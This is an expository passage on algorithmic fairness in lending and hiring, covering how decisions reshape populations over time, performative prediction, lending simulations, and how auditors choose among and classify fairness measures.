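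Decisions can change more than credit scores. A graduate who gets a job gains the experience that the next employer asks for, and a borrower who invests a loan well becomes richer. People also adjust their effort in response to decisions. In the model from *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally* (Liu, Wilson and colleagues, 2020), people choose whether to invest in becoming qualified based on what their group can expect to gain under the decision rule. If employers seldom hire from a group, its members have less reason to train, and employers will then find fewer qualified applicants among them.

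Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues, in *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, simulate loan applicants who may stop applying after repeated unjust refusals or after seeing how their peers fare. These departures can make a fairness measure look better. Suppose 100 women who would repay apply for loans and the bank approves 60 of them, a true positive rate of 60%, while the rate for men is 80%. If 25 of the 40 rejected women stop applying, the bank can approve the same 60 women out of 75 next year, which raises their rate to 80% and closes the gap without any more women getting loans.

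### Performative prediction

A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it is about. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a traffic forecast. If it predicts that a road will be clear, drivers switch to that road and fill it. A video recommendation instead helps its prediction come true, since people are more likely to watch a video that the platform displays prominently.

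Ordinary machine learning assumes a fixed population D and looks for the model θ with the lowest average error on it, written Risk(θ, D). In performative prediction, the population depends on the model, so D becomes D(θ), and the error that matters is

performative risk = Risk(θ, D(θ)).

A model is performatively stable if no other model would have lower error on the data that the first model's use produces. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have lower error when each is measured on the data that its own use produces. A stable model is not necessarily optimal.

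Suppose a bank predicts a group's default rate and charges more interest when the prediction is higher. The extra interest causes some defaults, so that

actual default rate = 5% + half the predicted rate.

If the bank predicts a 20% default rate, the actual rate is 15%. It retrains on the new data and predicts 15%, and the rate falls to 12.5%. After several more rounds, both settle at 10%. The prediction then matches the actual rate, so the bank has no reason from the data to change it. But if the bank had charged the group as if its default rate were 4%, only 7% would have defaulted. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such stable points to echo chambers for this reason.

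Retraining settles in this example because the default rate moves only half as far as the prediction. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present a theorem that retraining converges on a single stable point if the population's response is weak enough and the error function is suitably smooth and curved. With a stronger response, there may be several stable points. Two groups of equally reliable borrowers could then end up with default rates of, say, 5% and 15% because the bank's first predictions about them differed. An accuracy audit at that point would find the predictions for both groups correct. The base rates assumed in the impossibility results may therefore partly result from earlier decisions.

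### Equal every year but unequal overall

Liu and colleagues' loan model covers a single round. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google extended it to many rounds in *Fairness Is Not Static* (2020), an early demonstration that one-step analysis can mislead. Srinivasan, one of the researchers, describes the results in *ML-fairness-gym* (2020).

One simulation compared two banks over 100 steps. The first maximized profit, and the second did so while keeping true positive rates equal across two groups. To equalize them, the second bank sometimes set a lower threshold for the disadvantaged group. More defaults followed, and the gap in credit scores between the groups grew wider than under the first bank. But the disadvantaged group also received significantly more loans. Whether it was better off depends on whether one judges by credit scores or access to credit.

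The simulation also showed that equal true positive rates at every step do not add up to equal rates over the whole period. Here is an invented example in which the bank becomes more cautious in the second year:

| Approved, among people who would repay | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 80 of 100 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Year 2 | 10 of 20 (50%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| Both years | 90 of 120 (75%) | 66 of 120 (55%) |

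This is Simpson's paradox again, as in the Berkeley admissions figures. Each year's audit would show perfect equality, but creditworthy members of group B had a much lower chance of a loan over the two years combined because most of them applied when the bank was cautious.

### The Eutopia lending simulator

In those simulations, a bank's decisions changed credit scores but not who applied. In *Simulating Eutopia*, Palit, Das and colleagues (2026) built a simulator in which applications also depend on earlier decisions. It has three blocks that run in a loop. In the decision block, a lender approves or rejects each applicant, using a policy it learns by trial and error. The evaluation block determines who repays. The lender earns interest on a repaid loan and loses the whole amount on a default. Borrowers become wealthier if they repay and are no worse off if they default. The social dynamics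 block then updates everyone's wealth and determines who applies next. People apply more often if their group is relatively wealthy or has recently had loans approved.

The population consists of 12,000 men and 12,000 women, based on census data in which the men are better off. Palit and colleagues compared two fairness targets, equal true positive rates (which they call "equality of opportunity") and equal average wealth (which they call "equality of outcome"). The second name can cause confusion. In the five families, outcome fairness concerns who gets the loan, so a target based on borrowers' later wealth belongs to impact fairness.

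The researchers built each target into the lender's goal in three ways. They rewarded it for the sum of the two groups' figures, rewarded it for the worse-off group's figure, or penalized it for the gap between them. With the penalty, the lender maximizes

profit − γ × gap,

where the weight γ rises while there is a gap and falls once the gap has closed. The table shows the average results of ten runs for a lender that takes into account how its policy changes the population. The last column divides the average growth in men's wealth by the growth in women's.

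| Target | Form | Profit (millions) | Wealth gap | Men's growth / women's growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | – | 7.50 | 1,181 | 4.67 |
| Equal true positive rates | Penalty on gap | 7.44 | 1,087 | 3.98 |
| Equal true positive rates | Worse-off group | 6.71 | 208 | 1.23 |
| Equal true positive rates | Sum | 6.76 | 535 | 1.78 |
| Equal wealth | Penalty on gap | 4.91 | 47 | 1.05 |
| Equal wealth | Worse-off group | 1.27 | 3,082 | 0.10 |
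| Equal wealth | Sum | 4.72 | 1,956 | 0.14 |

A penalty on the gap in true positive rates had almost no effect. The lender soon equalized the rates, γ dropped, and the lender then pursued only profit. The men started out wealthier, so they applied about four times as often and received about four times as many loans per person. True positive rates cover only applicants, so they did not reflect this difference. Under the three versions of this target, 15% to 26% of each group never received a loan. The share of women receiving a loan in a given period peaked early at about 5% to 7% and then declined, while the share of men rose to 9% to 12%.

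Penalizing the wealth gap nearly closed it, and the lender kept about two-thirds of the maximum profit. Almost everyone received a loan at some point. The penalty stayed in force because the gap was always at risk of reopening.

The other two versions of the wealth target left larger gaps than the profit-only lender did, this time with women ahead. The choice of formula therefore mattered as much as the choice between wealth and true positive rates. Chance also mattered, since the gap of 208 in the third row has a standard deviation of 1,329 across the ten runs. A standard deviation that large is impossible if all ten gaps are zero or more, so the average seems to combine runs in which men ended up far ahead with runs in which women did.

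A lender that ignored its effect on the population usually ended up approving nearly everyone, and men's wealth then grew about ten times as much as women's. The lender in the sixth row also ended up approving everyone, but women's wealth grew ten times as much as men's. The two lenders ended with the same policy but opposite wealth gaps, which suggests that an early lead largely decides which group stays ahead in this simulator.

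### When a fairer policy is better for both sides

In Eutopia, closing the gap cost the lender a third of its profit. Valdrighi and colleagues asked when a fairer policy could leave both the lender and the borrowers better off. They start from the usual menu of policies, each of which minimizes

(1 − λ) × lender's loss + λ × unfairness

on existing data, where λ is the weight given to fairness. On those data, a fairer policy always costs the lender something or, at best, nothing. They then judge each policy on the population it creates. A policy with a higher λ "dominates" one with a lower λ if it is at least as good for the lender and at least as fair after deployment, and strictly better in one of these respects.

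Their main condition concerns disadvantaged applicants on whose loans the lender expects to break even. If accepting these applicants leaves them, on average, in a state that costs the lender less than rejecting them would, then giving fairness little or no weight is a mistake for both sides. This holds for the Rawlsian measure, which depends only on the worse-off group. Under the egalitarian measure, the lender can also reduce the gap by rejecting more of the advantaged group. In that case, the lender's gain on the disadvantaged group must outweigh its extra loss on the advantaged group, and the disadvantaged group must not overtake the advantaged one.

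Suppose a bank earns 1 unit on a repaid loan and loses 5 on a default, so it breaks even on applicants with an 83% chance of repaying. If one of them repays, her score rises and her chance of repaying the next loan might be 92%. That loan is worth 0.92 − 0.08 × 5 = 0.52 units to the bank. If she defaults, the bank turns her down next time and loses nothing more. The first loan brings an expected future gain of 0.83 × 0.52 = 0.43 units, so the bank can also profit from lending to people slightly below the break-even point.

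Valdrighi and colleagues tested this on the 2003 credit scores by simulating 500,000 applicants. A default lowered a score by 150 points and a rejection lowered it by 50. They tried three values for the gain from repaying, using the Rawlsian measure:

| Points gained by repaying | Fairness weights below this were worse overall | Cut-off for Black applicants at that weight |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | 0.09 | about 620 |
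| 75 | 0.19 | about 580 |
| 150 | 0.27 | about 550 |

The profit-maximizing cut-off for Black applicants was about 655. The more a loan could help a borrower, the more weight fairness needed to reach a policy that no fairer one could beat. Under the egalitarian measure with a gain of 75 points, the lender's advantage disappeared. White applicants made up 88% of the population, and the loss from rejecting more of them outweighed the gain from lending to more Black applicants.

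The lender gains by looking ahead rather than by being fair. A bank that considered its customers' next loan would lower its cut-off for both groups even if it cared only about profit. The effects of short-sighted lending can therefore look like a conflict between profit and fairness.

Error counts can also be a misleading measure of the lender's interests, because they can fall when loans harm borrowers. Imagine 100 applicants who each have a 48% chance of repaying. A bank that rejects them all twice is wrong about 48 of them each time. If it lends to them instead, 52 default and their scores collapse, so that perhaps only 15% of them would repay another loan. Next time, the bank rejects those 52 and is wrong about only 8. It lends again to the 48 who repaid and is wrong about 25. It therefore makes 33 errors in the second round, compared with 48 if it had rejected everyone both times, even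 if nobody's score has risen.

Valdrighi and colleagues found this effect in a simulation where scores could only fall. As the fairness weight rose from zero, the lender's accuracy improved while Black applicants' qualifications declined. The lender's performance never improved when they measured it by profits and losses on loans. On some measures of unfairness, a group's burden can also fall because its members are doing worse, since a person who was wrongly rejected and then becomes less creditworthy no longer counts as wrongly rejected.

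### The price of fairness in the short and long run

Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, define the price of fairness as the largest share of profit that a fairness requirement can cost:

price of fairness = maximum over all cases of (1 − best profit with the requirement / best profit without it).

They require that the gap between the groups' average scores after a decision stay within a set limit. In a single round, the share of profit a bank loses to this requirement can approach 100% as the limit approaches zero, even if the groups are almost identical. Suppose the groups differ only in that a few members of group A are the only applicants worth lending to. Each loan to them would probably raise group A's average and widen the gap, so a bank that had to keep the gap from growing could not lend at all.

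Over many rounds, the bank can lose little profit overall if it is willing to accept temporary losses. In the outcome-curve example, the bank broke even at an 80% chance of repayment, but a loan raised a borrower's expected score whenever that chance was above 67%. Lending to an applicant with a 75% chance would on average cost the bank a quarter of what it earns on a repaid loan, but would raise the applicant's score by about 19 points. Jabbari and Wang's simplest policy is to select everyone whose score is likely to improve, including these temporarily unprofitable applicants.

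If scores have a maximum, members of both groups gradually rise toward it. The advantaged group reaches it first, the other group catches up, and the bank then earns steady profits from both. Jabbari and Wang prove versions of this result under two sets of strong conditions. In the first, selected people rarely fail, and each success cuts their chance of failing by at least two-thirds. In the second, the bank observes several attempts before it changes anyone's score, which reduces the effect of bad luck. In both, the bank never selects people whose scores it expects to fall, so the policy does not narrow any gap that is due to those people.

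In a simulation with a million people and 100 rounds, the investment policy narrowed the gap and earned more than any of three alternatives, including one that maximized immediate profit. It did so even though the simulated success rates did not meet the condition about rapidly falling failures.

### Assumptions that change the result

These results come from proofs and simulations, and they differ largely because the models make different assumptions about what a decision does to people.

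| Model | After repaying | After defaulting | After rejection | Who applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Score rises | Score falls | No change | Fixed |
| Palit and colleagues | Wealth rises | No change | No change | Depends on wealth and past approvals |
| Valdrighi and colleagues | Score rises | Score falls | Score falls in the main tests | Fixed |
| Jabbari and Wang | Score rises, up to a maximum | Score falls | No change | Fixed |

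The harm a default does to the borrower may matter most. In Eutopia a loan can never hurt a borrower, so the 15% to 26% of people who never get one have missed out. With the losses that Liu and colleagues assume, some of those people would be better off without a loan, and a policy that lent to almost everyone could do a lot of harm.

Losing points for being rejected has the opposite effect. If a rejection takes away 50 points, as in the tests by Valdrighi and colleagues, a loan becomes better than a rejection at a 44% chance of repaying instead of 67%.

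Gaps also close more easily when the advantaged group cannot keep pulling ahead. Unlike wealth, credit scores have a maximum, and in Eutopia wealthier people also apply more often. Jabbari and Wang's result is therefore more plausible for credit scores than for wealth. Two people with the top score may still have very different savings.

The time horizon can also reverse a recommendation. *The Long Arc of Fairness* (2022) describes a model of college admissions in which the best policy for the current generation alone involves no positive action. It also reports that a fairness constraint can help or harm people later, depending on the details of the problem, as the table above would suggest.

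A gap between groups may reopen after it closes. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025) models two groups with equal advantages and finds that they reach parity on average over the long run, but chance repeatedly separates them for a while. If one group has a very small advantage from network effects, the separation can become permanent. An auditor who found parity once would therefore need to keep checking for it.

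### The field data needed

Ordinary credit records cannot show which assumptions are right. Palit and colleagues point out that the standard datasets are snapshots of lending under one acceptance rule, without repeated applications or changes in policy. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner make a related point about performative prediction. A bank can test whether its model is stable by collecting new data and checking whether another model fits them better, but the data do not in general show how that model would perform once people had responded to it.

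One solution would be to try out many policies on real borrowers, but Palit and colleagues object that this could mean using rules expected to harm a protected group. Less risky comparisons could provide some of the answers. Applicants just above a bank's cut-off differ little from those just below it, so following both groups for several years would show how a loan affects people at the margin. This would help to test the condition set out by Valdrighi and colleagues, which depends on exactly these people. The records would need to cover income and savings as well as credit scores.

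A comparison around one cut-off can't show whether a whole group applies less often after years of refusals, because people on both sides of the cut-off belong to that group. Researchers could instead compare regions where lenders changed their policies at different times, counting both applicants and people who did not apply. They would also have to separate a loan's direct effect from its later effects, such as easier access to the next loan, and from differences between the groups that would have arisen anyway. Lear and Zhang's causal method splits a long-run gap into these three parts.

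Such studies would also have to be larger than the Colorado child protection trial, which could not establish whether the gaps between groups had narrowed.

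## How distinct the five families are and how to choose among them

Few employers or banks can wait years for evidence of that kind, so they usually choose among measures they can compute sooner. Sorting measures into families should make this choice easier, because an auditor can first decide what matters and then look for a formula. Some measures, such as the selection rate and the gender bias score, clearly belong to one family, but several others could go in more than one.

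### Measures on the border

Fabris and colleagues class a gap in true positive rates as an outcome measure because qualified candidates want to be selected. But *Algorithmic Fairness in Business Analytics* (De-Arteaga, Feuerriegel and Saar-Tsechansky, 2022) describes equalized odds, which also compares true positive rates, in terms of prediction errors that may be more frequent for one group. Both descriptions are accurate, because rejecting a qualified applicant is a prediction error and also denies the applicant something they wanted. Fabris and colleagues put the balanced classification rate in the accuracy family, although it is the average of the true positive and true negative rates.

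The other half of the average is the true negative rate. The employer wants unqualified applicants rejected, but those applicants do not, so the average no longer shows how well a group's members fare. Similarly, dropping the sign of an error turns an outcome measure into an accuracy measure.

To sort measures by viewpoint, the auditor has to know which decision people want. In hiring, a false positive is an unqualified applicant who gets the job, so a high false positive rate benefits applicants. In Amsterdam's welfare model, a false positive was someone the city would investigate for no good reason, so a high rate was a burden on applicants. The false positive rate could still count as an outcome measure in both cases.

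Lending is harder, because a false positive is a loan to someone who will default. In the simulations by Liu and colleagues, that borrower's credit score drops by 150 points, while in the Eutopia simulator a default has no effect on the borrower. If the auditor doesn't know which is more realistic, a gap in false positive rates shows only that the bank makes more mistakes about one group. The distinction between outcome and accuracy fairness therefore depends partly on facts about impact.

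Mutual information amplification seems to be in the wrong family altogether. Its first term is the information that decisions carry about group membership,

MI(decision, group) = Σ p(d, g) · log₂[ p(d, g) / (p(d) · p(g)) ],

which is zero only if p(d, g) = p(d) · p(g) for every decision d and group g. That means every group has the same selection rate. The decisions therefore reveal nothing about group membership exactly when demographic parity holds. Yet Fabris and colleagues class the measure under process.

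Suppose the employer with 200 applications replaced its system with two lotteries, drawing 50 names from group A and 32 from group B. Only group membership would then affect an applicant's chances. The measure would still be about −0.05 bits, because it depends on the selection rates and not on the reasons behind them. It would fit better in the outcome family, as a way of comparing the gap in selection rates with the gap in the target.

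The other two process measures in the survey's table don't examine the decision rule either. Sensitive AUC describes the applicants' files, and ground truth regression describes the target. Ground truth regression closely resembles log rank regression, which the survey classes as an outcome measure. Log rank regression estimates how much group membership affects a person's position in search results, after accounting for factors such as skills and education. An auditor who wants to know how a system reaches its decisions needs a method that isn't in the table, such as an attribution method or a causal model.

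Even the survey classifies salary difference inconsistently. Its table lists the measure under impact, but its discussion of how to choose a measure describes it as "focused on outcome fairness". The original version of the measure used wages that nobody had earned, so it is closer to an outcome measure that gives more weight to better-paid jobs.

### Whether one principle could do the sorting

Viewpoint distinguishes outcome fairness from accuracy fairness but not from impact fairness, since outcome and impact fairness both take the viewpoint of the person being decided about. Viewpoint is also little help with a stereotyped advertisement, which may affect people who never apply.

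Sorting the measures by stage separates impact from outcome, because later effects take longer to appear. But it splits the process family. Fabris and colleagues note that an auditor can compute sensitive AUC and ground truth regression before the final model exists, but mutual information amplification only afterwards. Sorting by stage also splits the outcome family, because an auditor has to wait for performance data to compute true positive rates but not selection rates.

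The best single way to sort the measures is probably by what the auditor compares, whether decisions, errors, grounds, portrayals or consequences. This puts mutual information amplification with the selection rates, where it seems to belong. But a true positive rate compares decisions with targets, so it would be grouped with the accuracy measures unless viewpoint were used as a tie-breaker. Ground truth regression would still not fit naturally into any family, because a biased target is a fault in the records and not in anything the system has done.

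### Rival sortings

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan reduce most group measures to three criteria. *The Fairness Field Guide* explains that this is possible because most measures depend only on how often each combination of group, target and prediction occurs. Independence, or demographic parity, requires the prediction to be unrelated to the group. Separation, or equalized odds, requires this only among people with the same target. Sufficiency, which includes equal precision, requires the target to be unrelated to the group among people with the same prediction.

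This sorting shows that none of the survey's 21 measures tests sufficiency. An auditor who worked only from the survey's table would never compare precision across groups, even though precision determined which group the loans helped in the loan version of the 200 applications.

Anyone can check by calculation which of the three criteria a measure belongs under. For example, Bian and You put bounded group loss, which sets a maximum average error for each group, under independence. But a system that makes no errors stays below any maximum and still violates independence whenever the groups' base rates differ. The three criteria are exact because they leave out so much, including the applicants' features, the wording of the advertisement and everything that happens after the decision.

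Tang, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning*, sort fairness questions by stage instead. Their example is a music school that admits violinists. An auditor first asks whether earlier committees discriminated, which would bias the school's records. If the records are sound, the auditor asks whether this year's committee judges applicants without bias. Finally, the auditor asks how admitted and rejected applicants develop afterwards, and how this affects their groups' presence among violinists.

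The first question covers bias in the target separately. Tang and colleagues use a simplified model of basketball to show why this bias needs its own test. In the model, gender affects a player's height, height affects position, and position affects points scored, but gender has no direct effect on points. An algorithm that predicts points from gender, height and position may still use gender directly. A test for direct discrimination could then detect none in the records but detect some in the predictions.

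This sorting also helps show who can fix a problem. The school controls its own admissions, but later careers also depend on the applicants and on outside funding. An employer whose only record of performance is its managers' ratings may never be able to answer the first question, so the order is less useful to that employer.

Here is where seven measures would go under each sorting:

| Measure | Five families | Three criteria | Tang and colleagues |
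|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in selection rates | Outcome | Independence | Prediction |
| Gap in true positive rates | Outcome | Separation | Prediction |
| Gap in precision | Not listed | Sufficiency | Prediction |
| Ground truth regression | Process | None | Data |
| Sensitive AUC | Process | None | Data |
| Gap in wages later earned | Impact | None | Impact |
| Gender bias score | Representational | None | None |

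An older distinction, from law and philosophy, separates fair procedures from fair distributions. Bian and You's summary table lists 16 distributive measures and four procedural ones. They class counterfactual fairness as distributive, while Tang and colleagues associate causal measures with procedure. Either classification makes sense, because counterfactual fairness compares two decisions about a person to find out whether an attribute such as sex affected the outcome. Bian and You also class deleting the sensitive attribute as distributive, which is harder to defend because it is purely a rule about what information the system may use.

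Tang and colleagues also discuss corrective justice, which concerns making up for a past wrong. If the music school wrongly rejected a violinist last year, a fair choice among this year's applicants does nothing for her. No measure in the five families would show whether the school had made amends.

De-Arteaga and colleagues sort measures into those defined by comparing groups, by comparing similar individuals, through a causal model, and through the benefit each person gets. Some definitions of the last kind don't aim for equality. Max-min fairness, for example, makes the smallest gain as large as possible. Suppose a city has 100 hours of coaching to divide between two job seekers, and each hour adds €2 to the first person's weekly pay and €1 to the second's. Max-min fairness gives about 33 hours to the first and 67 to the second, which in this case makes their gains equal, at about €67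 a week each.

Proportional fairness gives the two people 50 hours each, for gains of €100 and €50. Moving ten hours to the first person would raise that person's gain by 20% and cut the other's by 20%, and no transfer would produce a net percentage gain. An impact measure that compared the two gains would show a €50 gap even though the division is proportionally fair.

### What each family needs

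An auditor's choice also depends on the available data. The table compares the families as researchers usually apply them.

| | Outcome | Accuracy | Process | Representational | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Target labels** | Only for some, such as true positive rates | Yes | Only for some | No | Sometimes |
| **Sensitive attributes** | Yes | Yes | Yes, except for approval surveys | Usually word lists or names instead | Yes |
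| **Access to the model** | Decisions, sometimes scores | Decisions or scores | None for sensitive AUC, many queries for attributions | Its text, images or vectors | Decisions |
| **Follow-up data** | Only if the target comes later | Only if the target comes later | Rarely | No | Yes, including on rejected people |
| **Earliest use** | When the system decides | When targets are known | Before training | Before anyone applies | Months or years later |
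| **Detects** | Unequal chances of selection | Worse predictions for one group | Proxies, or different reasons for similar people | Stereotyped or demeaning portrayals | Unequal benefit or harm |
| **Misses** | Careless selection and later harm | Who gains from the errors, and biased targets | Unequal results of a fair rule | Whether decisions are biased | Unfair reasons for a decision |

Nearly all the measures need sensitive attributes, which can be the hardest data to get. Fabris and colleagues explain that European data protection law bans most uses of information about ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation. Consent is one of the exceptions, but an applicant's consent to an employer is generally invalid because the applicant isn't free to refuse. An employer's own auditor may therefore be unable to compare ethnic groups, even with full access to the model.

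An outside auditor often knows applicants' groups but not their true outcomes. She can send a system invented applications, choose each applicant's group, and compare selection rates, but nobody knows how well an invented applicant would have done the job. *P2NIA* (2025), a paper on auditing systems from the outside, calls access to true labels a strong assumption.

*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) distinguishes auditors who see only decisions from those who also see scores or logits, the raw numbers that a model converts into probabilities. Scores contain more information, but auditing them is only a substitute for auditing decisions. Suppose half of group A scores 0.9 and half scores 0.1, while everyone in group B scores 0.5. Both groups average 0.5, but a threshold of 0.6 would select half of group A and nobody from group B.

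### How EquiHire chooses

Fabris and colleagues illustrate the choice with EquiHire, a fictitious company that wants to check its candidate search for fairness by ethnicity. It considers only the measures in the survey's table and eliminates most of them:

1. Ethnicity has more than two values, so EquiHire discards measures that compare only two groups, such as the difference in selection rates.
2. It wants to explain its approach to the public, so it discards measures that are hard to interpret, such as NDKL.
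3. It learns how suitable candidates were only long after hiring, so it discards measures that need the target, such as the gap in true positive rates.
4. It can see who gets hired, so it doesn't need a measure that covers many possible cut-offs.

EquiHire chooses the ratio of the lowest selection rate to the highest. It also measures salary differences among the people hired through its systems.

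The first step is inconsistent, because the survey's table also lists salary difference as a measure for two groups. EquiHire could extend it by comparing the highest-paid group with the lowest-paid, but it could extend the difference in selection rates in the same way. Comparing the lowest and highest rates can also mislead when groups are small. If six ethnic groups had 20 applicants each, and every applicant had a 30% chance of selection, the ratio of the lowest rate to the highest would fall below 0.8 about 99% of the time by chance.

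The third step is wrong because the performance data are only delayed. EquiHire could monitor selection rates every month and check true positive rates once a year, after those data arrive. Without the yearly check, it could miss the careless selection that equal selection rates can hide. The true positive rates would also need careful interpretation. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), which concerns machine learning in human resources, warns that equal true positive rates can misrepresent fairness when the groups' distributions of risk differ, as in Hedden's two rooms of coins.

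Salary difference leaves out everyone who didn't get a job. Suppose EquiHire places ten people from one group, five at €30 an hour and five at €20. If it stopped placing the five lower-paid people, the group's average wage would rise from €25 to €30. Judged by salary alone, the group would seem better off, though the selection-rate ratio might show the lost jobs.

The fourth step raises the question of whose decisions EquiHire is measuring. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that people may follow an algorithm's advice more readily for one group than for another, so unbiased recommendations can still lead to unequal decisions. A low ratio among hires could come from the search software or from the recruiters who use it. To tell which, EquiHire would need the ratio for the search results as well as for the hires.

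The larger problem is that EquiHire chooses its measures by convenience, without first considering what might be going wrong for candidates. Fabris and colleagues do say that the scenario is not a fixed recommendation, and they advise practitioners to use several families. *Measuring the right thing* (2025) argues that auditors need to justify their choice of metric, and suggests that a lender could ask which statistical metric matters most for people's finances, which in the loan example would be precision. If EquiHire were mainly worried that suitable candidates from some ethnic groups never appeared in its search results, it would need true positive rates, which it rejected because they arrive late.

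### Which measures people use

Researchers seldom explain their choices much better than EquiHire does. In *How is fairness measured in practice?*, Putman, Lewis and Rudoler reviewed 312 articles from 2015 to early 2025 that used real data to study the fairness of algorithms' predictions. The typical article used three measures, and together the articles used 144 different measures a total of 989 times. About 80% of those uses involved measures based on the confusion matrix.

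| Reason given for the measures | Articles | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Others had used them before | 235 | 75.3% |
| A plausible argument, without evidence | 32 | 10.3% |
| Evidence that they suited the case | 15 | 4.8% |
| The article repeated an earlier study | 11 | 3.5% |

The remaining 19 articles apparently gave no reason. None of the 312 reported consulting the people the algorithm made predictions about, and only two involved the people who would use it. A measure may still suit its purpose when an article merely cites earlier use, and some researchers may have consulted people without mentioning it, but readers of most of these articles can't tell. Only eight articles compared an algorithm with human judgement, so the rest offer little evidence on whether automating a decision makes it fairer.

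Putman and colleagues also describe concerns about "fairness washing", in which a developer tries many measures and reports only the flattering ones. In the example with 200 applications, the employer could truthfully report no gap in true positive rates, false positive rates or accuracy, and leave out the 18-point gap in selection rates and the 30-point gap in precision.

Companies seem to care a great deal about whether a measure is easy to explain. Fabris and colleagues suggest that the selection-rate ratio is popular because lawyers, recruiters and executives can understand it, and because the four-fifths rule at least appears to give it legal backing. LinkedIn chose a different standard for its candidate search, where it adjusts the ranking so that the share of women near the top matches their share of the people who meet the recruiter's requirements.

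Some developers don't compare groups at all. In the interviews for *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), some described using measures such as demographic parity and equalized odds, while others had no fairness metric. At least seven said they inferred fairness from general performance measures such as accuracy. This can be badly misleading, because accuracy can stay just as high when an employer rejects a whole group.

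The choice of measure is more convincing when it responds to a known flaw in the data. *Access Denied* (2025), which studies what data auditors need, uses demographic parity for a model that predicts reoffending, on the grounds that auditors would probably want to avoid the recorded outcomes because of historical racial bias in re-arrests. For a public health model, it averages the gaps in true positive and false positive rates. If the auditor keeps the signs of the gaps, they can cancel out. For example, if group B's true positive rate is 10 points lower than group A's and its false positive rate is 10 points higher, the average is zero, even though the system makes more errors of both kinds for group B.

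People outside the field may not want a single measure for everything. *I think this is fair* (2025) had stakeholders choose metrics and acceptable gaps for the features they considered important. Of the 26 participants who focused on fair outcomes, only six made the same choice for every feature, and most of the others used two or three metrics. Choosing separately for each feature may have encouraged this variety. But someone could reasonably want equal selection rates for men and women while accepting a gap between age groups that reflects experience. An audit that applied one measure to both would not address that person's concerns.
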